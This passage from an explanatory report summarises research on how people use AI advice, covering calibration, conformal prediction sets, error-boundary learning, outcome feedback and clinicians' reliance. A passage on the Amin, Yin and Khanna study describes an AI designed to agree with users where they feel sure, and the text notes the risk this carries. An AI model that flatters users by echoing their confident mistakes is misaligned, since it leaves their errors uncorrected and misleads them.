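The measure that Mayne and colleagues used for language models also allows a rough comparison of the experiments with people.

| What people saw | Model they predicted | Correct without it | Correct with it | Wrong predictions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME weights (Hase and Bansal) | Income, from census data | 71% | 82% | 38% |
| Counterfactual steps (Hase and Bansal) | Income or film reviews, after an edit | 63% | 66% | 7% |
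| Grad-CAM heatmaps (Colin and colleagues) | Huskies and wolves | 62% | 82% | 54% |
| Concepts (Geng and colleagues) | Huskies and wolves | 68% | 85% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM heatmaps (Colin and colleagues) | Kit foxes and red foxes | 60% | 54% | −16% |
| Concepts (Geng and colleagues) | Kit foxes and red foxes | 86% | 84% | −13% |
| GPT-4's own reasons (Hong and Roth) | GPT-4, on yes-or-no questions | 61% | 63% | 5% |

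The experiments used different images and participants, so small differences between rows mean little, and the gains of 5% and 7% could be due to chance. Even so, the newer concepts did not remove a larger share of wrong predictions about huskies and wolves than Grad-CAM had years earlier.

How well people can predict a model seems to depend more on the kind of model than on the kind of explanation. People learned to predict the husky model because it followed a rule they could put into words, which was to look at the background rather than the animal. A heatmap is a good way to discover such a shortcut. LIME did best on the census data, where each weight belonged to a named feature, such as education. A short formula, like the one for apartment prices, is even easier to predict. None of the explanations revealed a rule behind the fox model's mistakes. GPT-4's written reasons helped when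 they stated the criterion it would use next, but readers couldn't reliably tell when they did.

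## Can calibrated uncertainty take the place of an explanation?

Someone deciding whether to accept an AI's answer may not need to know the reasons behind it. If they know how likely the answer is to be right, and how likely they are to be right themselves, they can choose the answer with the better chance. Many systems produce a number that looks like such a probability. A neural network that classifies images, for example, gives every possible label a score, and the scores add up to 1. But answers with a score of 0.8 aren't necessarily right 80% of the time.

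### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the share of its answers that turn out right. To measure how far it falls short, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

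ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

where N is the total number of answers and nₘ is the number in bin m.

Suppose a system answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%. It gets all five right in the first group and two (40%) in the second. Its confidence is therefore 10 points too low in the first group and 20 points too high in the second. Each group has half the questions, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

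Another system answers the same questions with 70% confidence every time and also gets seven right. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user choose which answers to trust. Someone who accepted only the first system's 90% answers would have made no mistakes.

The system that always gives 70% lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first system's seven right and three wrong answers form 21 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 15 pairs and the same confidence in six, so the AUC is (15 + 3)/21, or 0.86. Every pair is tied for the other system, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as chance.

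Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. With a long enough record, a developer could relabel the first system's 90% as 100% and its 60% as 40%, but no relabelling would separate the other system's right answers from its wrong ones. Even a constant 70% has some use, though, because a person who is only 50% sure of their own answer should switch to the system's.

### Showing people the number

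Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. The workers made their own prediction, then chose between it and the AI's. Some also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. Some groups had to choose without seeing the AI's prediction.

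Workers who saw the AI's confidence chose its prediction more often when that confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it chose the prediction about equally often whether confidence was high or low. But seeing the confidence didn't make the final predictions measurably more accurate. The workers alone were right 65% of the time and the AI alone 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. The cases where its confidence was low were also hard for the workers, so their own answers were no better. When its confidence was very high, they mostly agreed with it already.

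In a second experiment, nine other workers saw a chart of Shapley values instead of the confidence score. They followed the AI about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high. So the confidence score affected when people trusted the AI and the explanation didn't, although neither improved their decisions. With only nine workers in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

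The workers in Bansal's experiment outperformed the AI they worked with, but every group that saw the AI's answers also saw its confidence, so the result doesn't show how much the confidence score contributed.

People's confidence in their own answer also affects whether they accept the AI's. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, when the AI's answer to a picture puzzle conflicted with a student's own, the student was less likely to adopt it if they had been confident beforehand. Each extra point on the five-point confidence scale reduced the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42%. This is sensible as long as people tend to be more confident when they are right.

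### When a calibrated score misleads

Experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people sometimes made better decisions with uncalibrated confidence scores than with calibrated ones. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proposed an explanation for this in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* and later tested it with a card game.

In a simplified version of the game, a player sees some cards from a pile and guesses whether a card drawn at random from the whole pile is red. The AI gives red a probability of 55%. Half of the piles with this score are 70% red and half are 40% red, so the AI is perfectly calibrated. But suppose the player sees mostly black cards from the 70% piles and mostly red cards from the 40% piles. A player who sees mostly red cards then has two reasons to guess red, the visible cards and the AI's score, but black is the better guess because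 the pile is only 40% red.

A player who always guesses red, as the AI suggests, is right 55% of the time, while one who goes by the visible cards is right only 35% of the time. The best strategy, which is right 65% of the time, is to guess the opposite of what the visible cards suggest. A sensible player is unlikely to discover it, because it means being less inclined to guess red after seeing more red cards.

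Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that such situations can arise even when the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is a fair guide overall. To rule them out, they require a condition they call alignment, which means that if either the AI's or the person's confidence rises and the other doesn't fall, the true probability must not fall. A developer can achieve this by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the card example, the AI would then show 70% to players who had seen mostly black cards and 40% to those who had seen mostly red. Players who followed it would be right 65% of the time. However, the system has to ask for people's confidence before it shows its own.

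In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), the same researchers had 703 people play the full game, in which players saw 21 of 65 cards. They chose which cards to show so as to vary how well the players' confidence aligned with the AI's. Players whose first guess was not the best one were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct it in the better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group. However, the groups saw different selections of cards, which may explain part of the gap.

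A fairer comparison is between two groups that saw the same kinds of cards, one with the original AI scores and one with scores adjusted to improve alignment. The adjustment cut the largest misalignment from 0.20 to 0.12 but raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 percentage points. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a finer adjustment to produce a larger gain, but they have not yet shown this.

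A calibrated score may also be the wrong score for teaching. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), beginners practised judging probabilities with an AI that was right about 94% of the time, then took a test without it. The researchers showed the AI's confidence in three ways and concluded that the display best calibrated to the AI is not necessarily the best for learners.

### Letting a formula combine the two

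A formula can combine a person's confidence with an AI's, so people don't have to weigh the two themselves. Suppose a person is 70% sure that a blurred picture shows a cat, and an AI is 90% sure that it shows a dog. If both are calibrated, their errors are independent and the two animals are equally common, the combined odds are the product of their separate odds. The person's odds for a dog are 3 to 7 and the AI's are 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 27 to 7, or a 79% chance of a dog.

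Errors are rarely independent, so Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a model that learns how strongly they are correlated. It treats the person and the AI as each giving a noisy internal score to every label, with a higher average score for the right one. If aH and aM measure how far the right label stands out for the person and the machine, relative to the noise, and ρ is the correlation between their scores, then the right label stands out for the pair by

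r = √[(aH² + aM² − 2ρ·aH·aM) / (1 − ρ²)]

In their data, ρ was about 0.7 for two people and about 0.4 for a person and a machine. If a is 1 for both people and the machine, adding a second person raises r from 1 to 1.08, while adding the machine raises it to 1.20. A machine with an a of 0.8 would still raise it to 1.09. So a machine that is somewhat worse than a person can be more useful than a second person, because it makes different mistakes.

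Steyvers and colleagues tested the model with 145 people and five image-recognition networks. Both sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. On the most distorted pictures, combining only the person's and the machine's answers gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the person's confidence (low, medium or high) raised this to 68.6%, and adding the machine's confidence instead raised it to 70.7%. With both, accuracy was 72.2%, and it reached 74.8% when the model also learned which categories the person and the machine each tended to confuse.

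Mixed pairs beat both two people and two machines only when the person and the machine were similarly accurate. These comparisons are between pairs, so they don't test for synergy. The formula also has to learn from cases with known answers. Still, the findings show that a person's knowledge can improve a joint decision without the person understanding, or even seeing, the machine's answer. However, the person no longer makes the final decision. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models, measuring a model's confidence by how predictable each option is to it.

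### Showing several possible answers

With conformal prediction, the person still makes the decision, but the AI gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the usual version works.

A developer first chooses an acceptable error rate α, such as 20%, and sets aside n cases with known answers that the model did not train on. Each case gets a score, usually 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so higher scores are worse. The developer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new case, the program shows every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

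With nine cases and an α of 20%, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score. If that score is 0.70, the program shows every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a skin rash a 45% chance of being eczema, 35% psoriasis and 12% melanoma, the doctor sees "eczema, psoriasis". If it gives eczema 90%, the doctor sees only "eczema".

The right answer will be in the set at least 80% of the time. This assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, and the set contains the right answer whenever it takes one of the first eight. The argument works for any model, however badly calibrated, although a poor model needs larger sets. It fails if the cases change, for example when a hospital starts to see different patients.

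Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over many cases and doesn't apply to any individual patient. Among 100 patients, a tool with 90% coverage could include the right diagnosis in its set for all 90 with common conditions and none of the 10 with rare ones. Hullman and colleagues point out that some published work wrongly describes the sets as giving "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

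The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With only nine calibration cases, the true coverage of a particular tool would have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points around the 80% target, compared with about one point for 999 cases. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that a guarantee that holds for any number of cases may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few.

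The size of a prediction set shows how uncertain the model is, but the set does not show which member is most likely. A doctor who sees "eczema, psoriasis" could not tell that there was still a 12% chance of melanoma, which might matter more than the other two diagnoses. With calibrated probabilities, she could weigh that chance against the harm of missing a cancer.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of conformal sets with 450 people. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, emotions in online comments, or the kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. A third worked alone, a third saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw conformal sets. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and participants knew how often.

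On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three. On the emotions, for example, they scored 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists. They gained most when the set contained a single label, which happened when the model's confidence was high. But the model alone would have scored 67.2% on the emotions, and it was also more accurate than the assisted participants on the names. People with conformal sets did better than both the model and people working alone only on the photographs. The trial had no group that saw the model's best answer with a percentage, so it can't show that a set is better than a stated probability.

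In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang and Kamali (2024) included a group that saw only the model's top prediction. On easy images, people with conformal sets did no better than that group, and sometimes worse. The sets helped somewhat with images unlike the model's training data, mainly when the sets were small. People need help with such images, but the sets' coverage guarantee assumes exchangeability, which is doubtful there.

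Some designers go further and forbid people to choose anything outside the set. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) reports that Straitouri and colleagues found this worked better than letting experts choose freely. Cresswell and colleagues note that the "experts" in the original study were computer programs, although a follow-up study used people. The rule stops people from wrongly rejecting good advice, but they can't correct the error when the set leaves out the right answer.

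### What language models know and what readers believe

A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure its confidence in an answer. People who use a chatbot usually see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the information about the model's confidence is lost this way. Participants read a model's answer to a question and its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The questions came from school and professional exams (for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2) or from trivia quizzes (for a small version of GPT-4o).

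The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants' estimates were only slightly better than chance, at 0.59 to 0.60. On the exam questions, participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. When they replaced a model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

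Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers varied the wording, the AUC for distinguishing right from wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference too small to matter.

The wording strongly affected people's estimates, which were lowest when an answer began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This only simulates a chatbot whose wording reliably matches its confidence, and nobody in the experiment used one.

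Simply telling a model to sound unsure can make its answers worse. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they would have the same velocity. But when told to express doubt, it argued that the carts might be moving in different directions.

The models in this study are far behind current ones, so its figures are not a guide to how well calibrated today's models are. The effect of length and wording on readers may have changed less, because it depends on people.

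A program can highlight the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, instead of stating that uncertainty in words. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) compared highlighting with a warning to verify the answer and with hints that left the answer unstated. Their 400 participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o.

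These measures reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people follow advice less often, including good advice. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and people liked the advice less with it. One problem may be that a model's uncertainty can be about wording rather than meaning, and readers can't tell which. Only the plain warning helped people rely on the right advice, and only on the LSAT. The hints helped people keep their own correct answers, but took much longer to read. Each person answered only two questions of each kind, so the differences between tasks may reflect those particular questions.

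### Who still says "I don't know"?

Someone with good reason to doubt both their own answer and the AI's can decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people with access to an AI almost stopped declining to answer. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about films and could always leave an answer blank or say they didn't know.

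The researchers chose the questions so that the AI would get them wrong. They asked about small visual details that people rarely describe online, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always gave a wrong answer. In the first four experiments participants could ask for its advice, and in the last the advice appeared automatically. In some groups, a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing.

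| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b (310 people) | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people without the AI were right 27.5% of the time and those with it 9.2%, so some people with the AI must have given up answers they would have got right on their own. Yet in the second experiment, where the researchers also asked about confidence, people with the AI were far more confident (75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6).

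Putting money at stake raised the accuracy of people with the AI from 10% to 17% in the second experiment and from 7% to 14% in the last. They also asked for advice less often when it was optional. In the third and fourth experiments, which reminded people of the stakes at every question, they said "I don't know" a little more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would increase "I don't know" answers less for people with the AI than for people without it, but they found no such difference.

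They argue that nobody could call this sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen the questions to make the AI fail. Guo and colleagues' objection to judging people by hindsight applies here, since someone who usually gets good answers from a chatbot has some reason to trust it about a film. With these stakes, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and people with the AI estimated their chance at about 74% on average. Their willingness to answer was consistent with their confidence, which was far too high.

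But the effect of money suggests that they could have done somewhat better. Having money at stake gave them no new information about the films or the AI, yet they overrode more of its mistakes. At least some of them must have had doubts or knowledge of their own that they had not bothered to use.

Marcoccia and colleagues also put the questions to newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models were often right, but all got the hardest question wrong, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Better models will leave people with fewer wrong answers to catch, but six film questions can't show whether the models' confidence drops when they are wrong. The experiments also didn't test whether people would say "I don't know" more often if the AI sometimes said it first, or if it attached a low probability to its answer.

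## Is it enough to learn when the machine errs, without knowing why?

Someone who has used a system long enough may know when to doubt it even if it never states a probability. A radiologist who has noticed that the bone-age tool reads a year high for small boys can subtract a year. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) define a system's error boundary as the division between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. A user's mental model of the system's errors is what they believe about that boundary.

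To see how people form such beliefs, they hired online workers to inspect objects on an imaginary assembly line with a robot called Marvin, which labelled each object defective or not. Workers could accept the label, which earned 4 cents if right and cost 16 cents if wrong, or press a button that always found the right answer but earned nothing. They saw the result after every choice. The researchers had assigned the defects at random, so nobody could learn to spot them, and the only way to make money was to learn when Marvin failed.

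In one worker's task, Marvin mislabelled every small circle. She first learned to reject its labels on small red circles, then lost money by accepting its labels on small blue ones. After about 45 rounds, she was rejecting its labels on small circles of any colour.

Workers generally got closer to the best possible score as they played. They did better when one combination of features described all the errors (red squares, say) than when there were two (red squares and small circles). They did worse when the objects had more visible features. If Marvin failed on most red squares and nothing else, workers still learned the pattern, though more slowly. But when it also failed on 15% of the other objects, workers hardly improved, and only about half made the best choice.

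The pay may explain part of that last result. Outside the pattern, this Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting its label earned one cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), and a worker who always pressed the button gave up very little. The researchers also left out the lowest-scoring quarter of the workers, which makes learning look easier than it was. Still, scattered errors are probably common outside the game, for example in forecasts of whether a defendant will commit another crime.

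### When an update moves the errors

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue that a more accurate AI can make its users' decisions worse. In their example, a doctor has learned over a year that she can trust a program's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

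They tested the idea with Marvin. After 75 of 150 rounds, its accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the new errors were a subset of the old ones. For example, if Marvin had failed on all blue squares, it now failed only on small blue squares. These workers earned more after the update. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had got right before, and they earned less than workers whose Marvin had never improved. The results of those who faced new errors stabilized once they had learned the new pattern.

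The researchers measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. If the old version is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, the new one is right in 850, and compatibility is 0.9, then the new version gets 80 of those 800 cases wrong. So more than half of its 150 mistakes are in cases where experience had given people reason to trust the system.

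On real data about repeat offending, hospital deaths and loans, compatibility was between 0.40 and 0.76. The new models had 25 times as many training examples as the old ones, so an ordinary update may reduce compatibility less. Developers can also penalize each new error during training. Up to a point, this made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy.

### Finding out who was right

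Marvin's users could learn when it erred because they saw the result of every choice. Most participants in experiments on AI advice get no outcome feedback. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's average and found that participants received it in only 10. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. In the table, a positive g means synergy.

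| | Results | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The effect of explanations with feedback could still be zero, but the gap between the last two rows is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94.

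This is a correlation between studies, because none of the 74 papers compared people who got feedback with people who didn't. The few that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, the 2021 experiment with beer reviews and LSAT questions gave feedback and showed synergy. But its AI was also no better than its users, and workers who saw no explanations did just as well. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis 12 times, each time adjusting for one other feature of the studies, and the effect was always in the same direction. That is reassuring, but ten papers are too few to separate the effects of several differences at once.

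A proper test would randomly assign people to four groups doing the same task with the same AI, and give them feedback, explanations, both or neither. It would then compare how the groups did on later cases, after they had time to learn. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should help people who get feedback much more than those who don't.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports an experiment that varied both how interpretable the AI was and whether people learned the outcomes. Both had only minimal effects on how well people did a prediction task. People lost trust after following advice that turned out worse than their own first guess, but changes in trust did not bring matching gains in performance. A single prediction task can't settle the matter, but this is a more direct test than comparing unrelated studies. The Max Planck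 Institute for Human Development says it is an open question how the re-analysis applies to chatbots, which could offer people more personal feedback and explanations.

Feedback can also mislead people if the recent cases are unrepresentative. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. After a round with feedback in which the AI was always right, people relied on it more and made more mistakes once it started to fail.

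People who get no feedback can judge an AI only by comparing its answers with their own. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) assumes that the chance a person follows the AI when unsure equals the share of cases in which it agrees with them when they feel sure. Under this assumption, a person whom the AI contradicts in 30% of the cases where they feel sure will ignore it 30% of the time when they need help, even if it was right in every dispute. The paper proposes switching between two AI models, one that agrees with people where they are confident and one that helps them where they are not. This raised accuracy in tests, but the tests used the same assumptions about how people behave. The arrangement might also harm real users, because an AI built to agree with them would leave their confident mistakes uncorrected.

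### Telling people about the weakness

Users don't have to discover where a system fails if someone who already knows can tell them. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger and colleagues (2025) told some participants about a specific weakness of the AI supporting them. These participants did better than those who had an AI but weren't told about the weakness, particularly when the AI erred. Rieger and colleagues call the version with this information "explainable AI", but participants learned where the system fails, and they could use that knowledge without a reason for any single answer.

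*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers routinely tell users how well an AI system does on particular groups of cases. Developers could do this because they already test their systems on many cases.

An overall accuracy figure is less useful, since it doesn't show which cases the AI gets wrong. In an experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 94 students compared faces with help from an AI that was right about 93% of the time. In different rounds, the researchers told them its accuracy was 95%, 70% or unknown. The students did about equally well each time.

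Knowing how a system works may not help people catch its errors. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Those who had read a description of how the assistant works understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The experiment was small, and perhaps the description led to more errors only because it made the assistant seem more trustworthy.

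Knowing why a system fails can affect whether people keep using it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) summarises an older study in which people used a simulated decision aid to look for camouflaged soldiers in 200 slides. How much they trusted and relied on the aid depended on whether they had a good explanation for its errors.

### Making people judge for themselves

Knowing when a machine errs doesn't help someone who accepts its answer without thinking. Some designers therefore make people give their own answer first, ask for the machine's answer, or wait before seeing it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that these measures, known as cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance in decisions about nutrition, compared with showing explanations immediately. But as Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, the study combined the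 results for several measures, so it is hard to tell which of them worked.

Another option is to give people only part of an explanation. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tried this with 474 people who looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected a text. Partial explanations made people accept fewer wrong suggestions, although the results varied with the difficulty of the task and how much people like to think things through.

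The face-matching experiments were less encouraging. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer either immediately or only when they pressed a key. They pressed the key for about a quarter of the pairs, and were no more accurate than when the answer appeared immediately. They followed the advice more readily when they had asked for it, which suggests they asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed some of its correct answers.

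In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict and could ask how similar the AI had found the two faces. When they asked, they followed the verdict less often, even if it was right, apparently because they asked when they already doubted it. Again, overall accuracy did not improve.

In the third, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. They were right 93.2% of the time, compared with about 92.3% when they saw the verdict from the start, a difference that could be due to chance.

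That small difference is the net result of a larger gain when the AI was right and a larger loss when it was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so if the AI contradicted someone's first answer, switching corrected a mistake when the AI was right and introduced one when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, people had already made the same mistake in 26% of cases, and its agreement gave them no reason to reconsider. In another 12%, they had been right but switched. In total, they gave the AI's wrong answer in 38% of these cases, compared with 28% when they saw the verdict from the start. Answering first helped when the AI was right, which it was for 37 of every 40 pairs, so the gains slightly outweighed the losses. With a less accurate AI, the losses might have outweighed the gains.

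The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed a more radical change, in which the AI presents evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Palod's experiment with exam problems and Cohen's with LSAT questions included similar material, but people still knew which answer the AI favoured, so we can't tell from the results what would happen without a recommendation.

Showing people only the evidence has a drawback when the AI is more accurate than they are. In the hypothetical hundred cases, the AI was right and the person wrong in 20, and a person who saw only evidence would have to recognise the right answer in each. That may be reasonable to expect with an argument or a legal question. With a forecast that nobody can check, people would lose a useful signal and probably gain little.

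### When to hand over

People sometimes have to decide whether to use a machine before seeing its answer. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel*, with 23 experienced quiz players in two tournaments. Before each round, teams chose two of the available AI systems, which they knew only by nicknames. On some questions an AI could buzz in and answer by itself, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. In one tournament, an AI interrupted a question after a few words about a man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

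Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. The researchers estimate that these teams got 79% of the gain they could have had with perfect foresight. Teams also muted more often on topics where the AI systems were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. They were worse at choosing when to mute. They muted too late in 73% of cases, when the AI might already have lost them points, and too early in 18%, by about ten questions on average.

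On other questions, players agreed on an answer and then saw both AI systems' answers, with confidence scores and written reasons. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Someone who always picked the better of the two AI answers would have scored 77.6%, so this was clear synergy. No group saw the AI answers first, so the result doesn't show that answering first was the reason.

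The teams seemed to learn which answers to trust. When the two systems disagreed, their success in picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. But 27% is worse than tossing a coin, which suggests that the early questions were unusually hard. Each round also had a different theme, so the improvement may partly reflect the questions. The players also rarely cited a system's reputation when they revised an answer, doing so in only 2% of cases. They cited agreement between the AI systems in 55%, their own knowledge in 35% and the written reasons in 4%. Agreement could mislead them, because when one AI repeated their wrong answer, they failed to adopt a right one 64.5% of the time.

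### New cases and new models

Knowing when a system errs can be enough if the system is stable and its errors follow a simple pattern. Marvin's users learned to outperform it without explanations. But they learned only about the cases they had seen, so the worker who knew about small red circles lost money on small blue ones.

Knowing why a model errs can help people predict its errors in kinds of cases they haven't seen. For example, someone who knows that a model tells huskies from wolves by the background can expect it to fail on a husky in an unfamiliar setting. But explanations seldom reveal such a simple rule, and people may also apply a false explanation to new cases. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, those who saw incorrect explanations of correct advice picked up faulty reasoning and still used it after the AI was gone.

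People also learn error patterns slowly when errors are rare. A Marvin that was wrong 20% of the time made about 15 mistakes in the 75 rounds before its update. A tool that is right 98% of the time would need 750 cases to make as many. A doctor who used it ten times a day would need 75 working days, and would have to find out the right answer each time. If the developer replaces the model every few months, much of what she learns may already be out of date by then.

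General knowledge of a model's reasons has the same weakness, since the next version may rely on the husky instead of the background. An explanation of a single answer doesn't depend on past experience with the model, so if a person can check it, as with a path drawn on a maze, it is as useful on the first day as after a year. Knowledge of the problem also stays useful after an update, as do facts about the set-up that the update doesn't change, such as that a tool receives the x-ray but not the patient's history.

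Developers or hospitals could help users learn faster by testing each new version on cases with known answers and telling users which kinds of cases it now gets wrong. Rieger's participants used such information well, but they had to remember only one weakness. A long list might help less, since Marvin's users did worse with two error patterns than with one.

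## What happens when clinicians are shown reasons?

The radiologists who used the bone-age tool had neither a list of its weaknesses nor a heatmap. Many other medical tools come with a heatmap, a marked region or a few written sentences, and researchers have tested how these explanations affect clinicians' decisions. As with laypeople, we need to know how much an explanation adds beyond the same AI's answer alone, both when that answer is right and when it is wrong, but many trials can't show this.

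### Rejecting good advice

A trial with head scans suggests that relying on AI too little can do more harm than relying on it too much. Medical researchers often worry about the second mistake, called automation bias, in which people accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 doctors and medical trainees looked for bleeding in 50 scans. They read every scan three times, in separate sessions: on their own, with the AI's answer, and with the answer plus marks on the scan. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty of the participants were expert radiologists, and the AI was right on 80% of the scans.

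Rejecting correct advice hurt participants' performance more than accepting wrong advice, partly because forty scans came with correct advice and only ten with wrong advice. A doctor who rejected a quarter of the correct advice would make as many mistakes as one who accepted all of the wrong advice. Still, participants tended to reject correct advice when they were very unsure, which is when they needed it most.

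Gaube and colleagues report that the marks reduced this problem, especially on difficult scans with bleeding. It is less clear how much the marks added to the AI's answer alone. In Yesil's summary, correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, but the comparison was with no AI. A doctor who is right 80% of the time alone would then be right about 88% of the time, and the answer without marks might have produced most of that gain. Yesil's only figure comparing answers with and without marks shows that participants found the marked answers more useful.

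*Calibrating Reliance* also found that clinicians ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. More than 300 medical professionals first gave their own answers to cases such as knee scans and heart traces. Seeing the AI's answers then raised their accuracy by only two percentage points. This result may not be independent of the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, which also included knee scans.

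### Marks and heatmaps

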